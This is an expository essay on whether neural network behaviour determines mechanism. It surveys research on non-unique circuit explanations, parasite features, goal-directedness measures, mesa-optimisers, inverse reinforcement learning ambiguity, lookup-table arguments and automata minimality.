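Even with fixed rules for what counts as a match, a network may match many algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could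 in principle compute.

They then followed two strategies that interpretability researchers use on larger models. In the first, they looked for *circuits*, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed. They found 85. Each circuit's activations were consistent with an average of about 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

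The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for where in the network it might be running. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found such matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

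These totals probably overstate the number of different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network may well contain the same step twice. A circuit also doesn't have to be minimal, so one of the 85 may be another with an unnecessary neuron added. And a part of the network that can compute XOR on its own may play a different role when the rest is present. These points would lower the totals, but they don't explain the second strategy's result that two different algorithms both passed a perfect causal test in a single network.

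There is some evidence that the problem persists in larger networks, where nobody can list all the circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by much smaller layers, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 working circuits in the small layers, each of which could complete a working circuit in the first part of the network, if one exists there. However, they had deliberately made the end of the network narrow enough to search.

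One of several responses Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept any explanation that helps people predict or control the network, even if it isn't unique. Physicists do something similar with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. However, two explanations of a network can fit every test the researchers ran and still make different predictions about what will happen if the network is damaged or trained further.

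Researchers could also choose the simplest explanation, but in these experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that using one more neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. They are more hopeful about stricter causal criteria, which would require researchers to account for the whole network and show that the parts an explanation leaves out make no difference. Such criteria would at least rule out circuits that work only in isolation.

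### How a flexible translation can fit almost anything

The small networks had many explanations even though the researchers matched algorithms only to plain groups of neurons. More flexible translations increase the number of explanations without limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers may use any reversible translation of a layer's activations, however convoluted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task.

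The theorem has five conditions. First, the set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Second, every layer must retain enough information to identify the input exactly. Third, every layer must have, for each possible output, a pattern of activations that leads to it. Fourth, the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps. Fifth, the network must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that all five are reasonable for modern networks, though they concede that the second and third can fail.

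The first three conditions help explain the result. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input from them and then calculate the algorithm's intermediate results. When a researcher changes one of these results, the translation can produce activations that make the network give the required output. The match is then perfect because the translation itself carries out the algorithm.

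Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose the answer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a flexible translation, the algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly before training, when their weights were random and they could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

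A network with random weights got a perfect score, which is a good reason to distrust the score. The same experiments also suggest ways to make the test stricter. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the match largely disappeared. The translation had apparently learned something about particular names, but an account of the model's procedure should apply to any name. Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

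Another option is to permit only linear translations, such as rotations. In the largest model, the match under this restriction improved as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training, which is roughly what one would expect if the test detected something real. But the restriction assumes that networks store information in a linear form, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do not. Researchers may therefore miss a real mechanism if they permit only linear translations, but they have no principled limit on how complex a translation can be if they drop the restriction. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

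### Unused information and linear translations

Linear translations also have a problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". They add one neuron that registers whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, and gender still has no influence on the verb.

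A linear translation can nevertheless make it look as if gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose the new neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the variable that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The translation replaces these two values with their sum and difference. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about a man and copies in the sum from a sentence about a woman, leaving the difference unchanged. The sum rises by six, so each of the original values rises by three. The variable that controls the verb goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". The model never uses the new neuron, but the intervention moved the neuron's information about gender into the variable that controls the verb.

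Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. Real models have no such artificial neuron, but they often contain information that plays no part in a given decision. In the 2026 paper, the researchers report finding parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear translations that were only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

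Some researchers don't consider this kind of intervention a mistake. In an earlier dispute about interventions that work through normally dormant pathways, Makelov and colleagues argued that these could misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that using such pathways was not inherently a problem and, as Méloux and colleagues recount, that the explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. Both sides have a point, because they have different goals. An engineer who wants to steer the verb can use the combined variable, whatever its origin, but it would give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know why the model wrote "is".

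The case also shows that a probe can find information the model doesn't use to choose the verb. The old and new models agree on all inputs and choose the verb by the same procedure, yet a probe would correctly find gender in the new one. To discover that the procedure is the same, a researcher has to trace the connections from the neuron, which is easy here because there are none. Tracing is harder in a real model, where everything in a layer may be connected to everything in the next, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult even to define when two directions in a network operate independently.

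Even so, interventions can rule out algorithms that tests of behaviour cannot. In the 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms on a small network that had learned the two-pair task. The first checks both pairs separately and then compares the results, the second checks only the left pair as a separate step, and the third starts by copying the first object. All three give the same answers on every input. With linear translations, the copying algorithm scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while the other two scored higher in the earlier layers. A researcher who accepts the linear assumption can therefore reject the copying algorithm. The other two are compatible, because checking only the left pair separately is a less detailed description of checking both. In the XOR networks, two different algorithms both passed perfectly, so choosing between them would require evidence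 or assumptions from outside the test.

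## Does goal-seeking behaviour imply goal-seeking machinery?

Some researchers suspect that if an agent achieves a difficult goal in a wide range of situations, mild assumptions would be enough to infer its mechanism from its behaviour. There may be few ways to build such an agent, and all of them may involve an internal goal and a search for ways to reach it. Nobody has proved this, and much of the disagreement is about how to state the claim precisely.

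### The correspondence conjectures

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Xu separated two senses of "goal-directed". An agent is behaviourally goal-directed if explanations that mention a goal predict its actions better than other explanations do. It is mechanistically goal-directed if such explanations predict its internal structure. Roughly, this means we can divide the agent into a goal and an *optimisation* process that searches for whatever best achieves that goal. People can be honest in the same two senses, by tending to tell the truth or by valuing it.

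A *correspondence conjecture* is the claim that, under stated conditions, an agent that behaves as if pursuing a goal also has internal machinery that represents and pursues it. Xu proposed a main conjecture with two branches, one about optimisation and one about the goal.

| Branch | If the agent or its goal looks like this from outside | then the conjecture expects this inside |
|---|---|---|
| Main conjecture | The agent is behaviourally goal-directed | A goal and a process that optimises for it |
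| Optimisation | The agent tends to achieve its goal | Explicit optimisation |
| Optimisation | It does so efficiently | A lot of optimisation power |
| Optimisation | It does so reliably | A robust optimisation mechanism |
| Goal | The agent appears to have one of a narrow range of likely goals | An explicit representation of that goal |
| Goal | The goal generalises desirably | A goal formulated in high-level concepts |
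| Goal | The goal is large in scale and reaches far into the future | A simple goal |

Storing a goal explicitly and choosing actions by comparing plans are separate properties, and a thermostat has only the first. It stores its target temperature but switches the heating on and off by a fixed rule.

Xu stated all the conjectures subject to "certain assumptions" and suggested two: "sufficiently complicated goals" and a "sufficiently diverse environment". Requiring complicated goals would exclude the thermostat, and requiring a diverse environment would exclude the wall follower. But Xu did not say how much complexity or diversity is sufficient. If "sufficient" just means "enough to make the conjecture true", the conjecture is true by definition and tells us nothing. Adam Shimi, who objected to the maze example, broadly agreed with the conjectures for agents that are competent enough and generalise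 well enough, but this also leaves "enough" undefined.

### Garrabrant's question

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* quotes Scott Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A huge lookup table seems to be a counterexample. One could reply that the architecture may be in the agent's history as well as inside it, since somebody or something had to fill in the table. Similarly, a wasp that repeats one fixed routine may not search for anything, but evolution found that routine by searching over many wasps. Including the history makes the implication easier to defend but less useful, because the search that produced the wasp's routine is over and won't help the wasp in a situation its ancestors never met.

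In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asks what is inside a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. He hopes for a theorem showing that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process. A proof that it merely behaves as if it had them would not count. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 to anyone who stated the theorem precisely and proved it before Wentworth did.

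Wentworth defined search by how it connects to the rest of the system. A search process takes in a description of a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan, with nothing else passing in or out except noise. It doesn't have to list every possible action. In the counter game, the search agent comes close to meeting this definition, but the remainder rule doesn't, because it has no place to insert a new goal.

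In comments on the post, Alex Flint offered possible counterexamples. A virus can make a whole population cough. A computer with a prepared exploit for an unknown security flaw can take over thousands of machines without a world model or any planning. Adam Jermyn replied that neither is robust, because people develop immunity and programmers patch the flaw. A virus that evolved to get round the immunity would be more robust, but the process of natural selection would then be a little like planning. Flint and Jermyn both found it hard to say whether that counts.

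Altair's hypothesised agent structure consists of a world model, a planner and a representation of values. He doesn't expect real systems to have these parts in ideal form, so he would like to measure how much agent structure a system has. He hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum agent structure a model could have, based on its size, running time and performance. In 2024 he wrote that this was not yet even a conjecture, because several of the terms were undefined. He also accepted that a whole class of agents might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure, and said he would find a proof of that equally exciting.

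### The argument, premise by premise

The informal case for all these proposals goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent succeeds in many environments.
2. It is too small to store an answer for each one.
3. So it computes its answers as it runs.
4. The only way to do this reliably is to search a world model for outcomes that meet a goal.

An agent that succeeds in many environments may still lack goal-seeking machinery, because the environments may differ only in ways that a simple rule can ignore, as loop-free mazes do for the wall follower. Altair notes that an agent may also do well by one measure while pursuing a different goal, if that goal is similar enough to produce good results on the measure.

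**The agent is too small to store an answer for each environment.** This rules out a lookup table, but a short rule can cover any number of environments. In the counter game, the remainder rule works as well starting from a million counters as from ten. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where following simple rules is enough to play perfectly.

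Almost any program, including the remainder rule, computes its answers as it runs, so the question is how much of an agent's work is left until then. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation by how many times it halves the set of options. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten halvings, and training could do all ten or leave some to the trained agent. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, so Hubinger and colleagues expected training to do most of the optimisation and produce a network of well-tuned heuristics. Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they act, which moves some of the work back to run time.

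The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an agent can only do this reliably by searching a world model. An agent can compute an answer without comparing alternatives. On an open grid, for instance, it can subtract its own coordinates from the goal's and walk the difference.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a much broader case against models and planners in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He and his students built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors more or less directly to motors. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. The robots had no central model of their surroundings and no planner. Brooks thought it was better to use the world as its own model, since a robot that can look again has little need to predict. Someone watching one of these robots could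 easily have thought it had a plan to explore the building.

But Brooks's robots could correct their mistakes as they went along. A chess player can't take back a losing move, so it needs either a prediction or a very good rule. Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on Wentworth's post, argued that rules fail against strong enough opposition. A thermostat can hold a room at a steady temperature against the weather, but not against a hostile civilisation that is trying to cool the room. To do that, a system would have to predict attacks that nobody had tried before and work out how to counter them. This is a good argument about extreme cases, but it applies less to an agent that has passed a few thousand tests with no adversary.

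Even an agent that models the world and plans may not have separate parts for the two jobs. Flint described an agent that starts with some plan and keeps adjusting it. At each step, it samples several possible world models, checks how well each fits its observations, and improves the plan a little for each model, giving more weight to those that fit better. According to Flint, this agent should arrive at the same plan as one that first settles its beliefs and then plans, although it would generally need more computation. Its memory never contains its overall picture of the world. One could answer that each sampled model is still a world model while it lasts, so Flint's agent is a stronger counterexample to Wentworth's requirement of separate parts than to the need for models.

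### When training might favour search

Even if search isn't the only way to succeed, training might still tend to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser by this definition, because the person who designed it did the searching. They call a trained model that is itself an optimiser a *mesa-optimiser*, and they discuss what would make training more or less likely to produce one.

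They expect varied, branching tasks such as chess and Go to favour search, because a search can work out the best action for a position that never came up in training. They also expect pressure towards short programs to favour search. The turns of one very long maze take a lot of space to write down, whereas a general maze-solving procedure is short, so training that favoured short programs might produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. Memory would also help, since a search has to store intermediate results. The presence of people might help too, because a model that can predict how people plan may be able to reuse that ability to make its own plans.

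Other conditions would work against search. Simple tasks do not need it, and a penalty on running time favours answers computed in advance. *Reachability* is also a problem, because training usually improves a network in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none. Training might then never produce a complete one.

These are reasons to think search more or less likely, and Hubinger and colleagues present them as hypotheses. They also acknowledge that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. In a later post, *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, Evan Hubinger wrote that if asked whether AI systems will run explicit search or do something "weirder and more complicated", he would always bet on the second. He still defended reasoning about search,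 because "something weirder" yields no predictions, and he asked critics to propose a better model. This is a fair defence of search as a working hypothesis, but it does not justify inferring search from behaviour.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid the question of machinery. In what he called the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals and predict that it will act on them. On his account, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. If having a goal means no more than this, behaviour can show that an agent has one, whatever its mechanism.

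MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their example is a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese, placed to its left or right, 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is, they first choose a candidate goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They then consider mice at every level of competence, from always getting the cheese to never getting it. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. Here, that behaviour chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*β* × utility), where *β* sets the competence. At *β* = 0 the mouse moves at random, and at *β* = ln 2 it picks the cheese 80% of the time.

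The score is the accuracy of the best of these models minus that of a random guess, where accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice. The best model's accuracy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess has an accuracy of ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

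MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without going over a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for the stated goal fell as the goal grew, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at the goal.

The only information the measure uses about an agent is how it behaves in its environment, so the wall follower and the searcher would get the same score in every loop-free maze. The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher includes. If an agent's "goal" can be to perform exactly the actions it performs, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes. An agent may also get a low score because the researcher left out the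 outcome it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that goals identified by reading a network's algorithm might hold up better in new situations, but in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more practical.

### Two kinds of definition under attack

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject both approaches. Their first objection to behavioural definitions is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always add another condition to the goal. They also object that the measure assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

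Mechanistic definitions have a different problem, since many internal arrangements can produce the pursuit of the same goal. A goal also doesn't have to be wholly inside the agent. A mouse that looks for something yellow may in practice seek cheese because of where it lives. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

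They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Their experiment supports this only weakly. The networks sorted points into groups and did not pursue anything, and goal-directedness would be hard to detect from raw weights because networks that do the same job can have very different weights. The point about detail is stronger, but how much it matters depends on the purpose of the description. An engineer may not care whether a mouse prefers mozzarella as long as some description of its goal predicts what it will do next.

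Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two approaches. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. Its behaviour looked goal-directed in several ways. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, and when a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also picked up the key in 17% of runs in which there was no door. All its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 67% were optimal in loop-free mazes. A planner that struggles with hard problems could produce this pattern, but so could a heuristic that heads straight for the goal and copes badly with detours.

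They then trained probes to read a map of the grid from the model's activations. About 70% of the cells in these maps were correct, and on average the maps placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the agent's suboptimal moves, 58% would have been optimal if the decoded map had been right, so Arghal and colleagues suggest that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these moves must have matched by chance, since there are only four directions and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the decoded map predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, unless the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, which makes a match easier.

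The researchers also did not establish that the model uses the information they decoded. They patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Patching a single layer at the points where their probes had worked did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The results support the claim that the model represents its goal, but they don't show that it searches for a route.

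### Which goal?

Even if we accept that an agent has a goal, we still have to find out which one, and its behaviour often fits several. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its behaviour in these mazes fits the goal of reaching doors and the goal of reaching red things equally well. To tell the two apart, we could test it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

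Some ambiguities survive every possible test. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's *reward function*, a score for each action in each situation, from what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the inference has two unknowns. One is the reward function, and the other is the *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy that results from the two together. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, all of these pairs fit:

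| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| +1 for cheese, −1 for none | Take the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for cheese, +1 for none | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | Go to the cheese whatever the rewards are |
| +1 for whatever the mouse in fact does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest reward |

The agent in the first row maximises a reward and the agent in the second minimises the negative of that reward, so they act identically in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Even a complete record of behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. This matters to anyone trying to help the agent, because a helper who believed the second row would take the cheese away.

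Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not identify the right planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the minimiser is about as simple as the maximiser. The pairs in the last two rows are even simpler when the agent is as complicated as a person, because any pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, and these contain hardly anything else. A sensible account of a person must also specify which actions are mistakes, which makes it longer. One could design a programming language in which the sensible account was short, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for any reasonable language.

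Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who can choose the agent's environments needs only a few to distinguish reward functions that explain its behaviour in one environment equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that give up some reward to act more randomly. They recover the reward function, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two rates of discounting the future. These results would settle the case of the red doors. But both require the observer to know how the agent plans, so they don't help distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser.

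The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who wants a reward function only to compute the best policy can use any function that gives the same best policies as the true one. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policies unchanged. When the ambiguity does matter, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which no observation could supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

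Examining the agent's internals would settle part of the question. If the mouse's brain contained nothing that varied with the value of an outcome, we could reject the first two rows of the table. Choosing between those two rows would be harder. Suppose a researcher found a signal that was high for cheese and low for no cheese, and saw that the mouse always took the action with the higher signal. The researcher could call the signal a reward that the mouse maximises, or call its negative the reward and say that the mouse minimises it. The two descriptions differ only by a change of sign, which is reversible, so no intervention on the signal would favour one over the other.

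## Complex goals and limits on size and running time

Xu suggested that the correspondence conjectures might hold for agents with "sufficiently complicated goals". A goal is complicated if only a long description can specify which outcomes count as success. This is different from the difficulty of the task, which is how much work success takes, and from the complexity of the mechanism, which is how much space or time it needs. Chess, for example, is very difficult but has a simple goal. Reciting a particular random thousand-digit number has a complicated goal, but it is easy for any machine that has the number in storage.

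Suppose an agent has to turn a board of 1,000 black and white tiles into one particular random pattern. The pattern contains 1,000 bits of information, which the agent has to store unless the environment supplies them. A complicated goal therefore sets a minimum size for the mechanism. If the board always starts white, the agent can store a list of tiles to flip and never look at the board. If the starting state varies, the agent has to check each tile against the pattern, so it must contain something close to an explicit representation of its goal. It still doesn't need search, because it can flip every tile that doesn't match.

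In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Xu also asked whether simple goals are more likely to be explicitly represented, and whether heuristics can approximate them more easily. On this board, the simple goal is the one an agent can pursue without representing it. The agent can make the whole board white by following the rule "flip every black tile", which doesn't require an internal representation of the finished board.

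### A conversation stored on tape

Limits on size rule out more mechanisms, most clearly lookup tables. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Programmers first list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, keeping those in which one party's replies all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

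Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He also considered the objection that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10^15 sensible sentences of twenty words (an admittedly arbitrary figure) and a conversation has a hundred of them, the list contains 10^1500 conversations. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is enough for his argument, but an observer who wants to know how a real agent works can ignore machines that nobody could build.

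However, an observer who argues from size is no longer relying on behaviour alone. Block imagined an opponent who adds to the definition of intelligence a requirement that the system avoid this kind of combinatorial explosion. He pointed out that this requirement is a condition on the internal process, which is what Block had argued for.

### How large the tables get

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) answered this kind of thought experiment with an argument about size. He imagined a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person looks up each list in the book and passes back the sum. The book would need 10^200 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque put at about 10^100, though the usual estimate is nearer 10^80. A partial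 table would be useless. With 10^20 entries, for example, it would have a one in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

A table for adding two ten-digit numbers needs 10^20 rows, which Levesque considered about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. Tables for agents with memory grow just as fast. If an agent receives one of four possible observations at each of 100 steps, its table needs a row for each of the 4^100 possible histories, or about 1.6 × 10^60 rows.

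Levesque then described smaller books that do the same job. Book B has a table of sums for single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Book D works with two digits at a time, and Book C with ten. We can count how often the person has to look up a stored sum when adding one list of twenty numbers.

| Book | Stored sums | Look-ups for each list |
|---|---|---|
| A, the complete table | 10^200 | 1 |
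| C, ten digits at a time | 10^20 | 20, plus some for the carries |
| D, two digits at a time | 10,000 | 300 |
| B, one digit at a time | 100 | 600 |

According to Levesque, a person who memorised Book A would not know how to add, but a person who learned B, C or D would. Those procedures take the numbers apart, look up simpler sums and combine the results, and they are easy to extend to longer lists. Levesque concluded that the behaviour is too complex for anyone to produce without really adding. He did not prove this, but it is hard to think of a counterexample.

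A size limit excludes Book A, but it still allows several procedures that carry out different steps, and Levesque was willing to count even a "bizarre" procedure as addition. He gave the example of multiplication. The school method for two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, while a quite different method published in 1962 takes only about *n*^1.58. An observer who knows only that a small program multiplies correctly can't tell which method it uses.

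Scott Garrabrant allowed the agent-like architecture to be in a table's history, or in whatever process brought the table to someone's attention. This covers a program that prints every possible table for the counter game, because somebody has to find the one that plays perfectly. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) says that nobody would have to invent the entries. If someone had a working computer model of a mind, automatic rules for rewriting programs could turn it into a table. McDermott argues that we could not then dismiss the table as unintelligent, because it might be an optimised version of an intelligent program. If so, the table would be evidence that a process once ran somewhere, but not that it runs when the table answers.

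### A cap on description length

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair proposes excluding the tables altogether by capping description length, which is roughly the number of bits it takes to write a mechanism down. If a table's entries follow a pattern, a shorter program that uses the pattern may fit under the cap, and Altair expects that program's structure to reflect the pattern. A ten-line program can do only a limited amount, so he would set the cap no lower than the length of a policy that has the full agent structure.

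A limit on program length makes predictions about behaviour much stronger. Suppose an observer knows that an agent's program is shorter than 100 bits. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 such programs. A program that makes a mistake in a tenth of all situations has a chance of 0.9^1000, or about 1.7 × 10^−46, of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests. Multiplying these numbers gives a probability of about 2 × 10^−16 that any program this short would be wrong that often and still pass. An agent that passes is therefore almost certainly right in at least 90% of situations. Without the limit, a vast number of policies would fit the same test results. The calculation requires the tests to be a random sample of the situations the agent will face, so it can't rule out mistakes caused by a trigger that the tests never include.

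The cap on program length is much less informative about mechanism. Two different programs of 90 bits may have the same policy. A cap also excludes only long programs, so any cap that allows a full agent allows every heuristic shorter than that agent. The wall follower is shorter than the searcher, and the remainder rule is shorter than a program that searches the counter game. Excluding short heuristics requires a task that is too difficult for them. Altair notes that if the measure of performance is easy, a policy might get a perfect score just by choosing its first few actions correctly, but he has not specified how difficult the measure should be.

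### Twenty-one states or a million

Xu used an analogy from computer science to explain how size can distinguish two descriptions of the same behaviour. A *finite automaton* reads a string of symbols one at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. In a *deterministic* automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but it may be far larger.

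A nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states to accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose 20th symbol from the end is a 1. It stays in its starting state until it guesses that a 1 it has just read is the 20th symbol from the end. That 1 moves it to the first of a chain of 20 states, and each later symbol moves it one state further. It accepts if the string ends when it reaches the last state.

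A deterministic automaton can't guess, so it has to keep track of the last twenty symbols, which takes 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. No smaller deterministic automaton works. Any two different strings of twenty symbols differ in at least one place, and adding the same symbols to the end of both can make that place the 20th from the end. The automaton must then accept one string and reject the other, so it must have been in different states before the symbols were added.

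Xu calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic if its behaviour is simpler to describe as nondeterministic, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. A deterministic automaton with a million states could be nondeterministic in its behaviour but not in its mechanism. Similarly, "it pursues this goal" might be the shortest description of an agent's behaviour even if the agent is a huge collection of heuristics. An observer who knew that the agent was too small to hold such a collection could rule out this mechanism.

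However, Adam Shimi doubted in a comment on the post that a nondeterministic mechanism makes sense, since a real machine is either deterministic or random. Anyone who argues from size also has to specify how they measure it. One could build a machine for this task from twenty switches that store the last twenty symbols. The switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so this is the million-state automaton, but it takes one sentence to describe. It would exceed a limit on the number of states but easily meet a limit on description length.

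### When the smallest mechanism is unique

If we know that a deterministic automaton is the smallest one with its behaviour, that behaviour determines its mechanism completely, except for the names of its states. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result in automata theory. To construct the smallest automaton, we put two strings in the same group if their correct answers always match when the same continuation is added to both. Strings in different groups must lead to different states, so the automaton needs at least one state for each group. The smallest automaton has exactly one state per group, and the groups also determine every transition.

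For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A four-state automaton could give the same answers by counting the 1s modulo four and accepting if the result is zero or two. An observer couldn't tell the two apart from their answers alone, but one who also knew that the automaton had only two states would know how it worked.

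A known limit on the number of states also removes the difficulty that Edward Moore found with finite experiments. If two deterministic automata with at most ten states each respond differently to some string, they respond differently to one of at most 18 symbols. There are 524,287 strings of 0s and 1s up to that length, including the empty one. An observer who tests them all can work out what the automaton will do with every longer string. If the observer also knows that the automaton has no unnecessary states, they can work out its mechanism, at least at the level of states and transitions.

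Héctor Sussmann proved a comparable theorem in 1992 for neural networks with a single output and one hidden layer, whose neurons apply the S-shaped function tanh. He called such a network irreducible if every hidden neuron affects the output, none is constant, and no two always have equal or opposite values. If two irreducible networks give the same output for every possible input, one can turn either into the other by reordering neurons and flipping signs. Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the output unchanged because tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*). With ten hidden neurons, about 3.7 billion settings of the weights are equivalent in this way, and they all describe the same mechanism.

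Sussmann's theorem identifies the weights but doesn't explain them. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight of their small XOR network and still found thousands of explanations of it.

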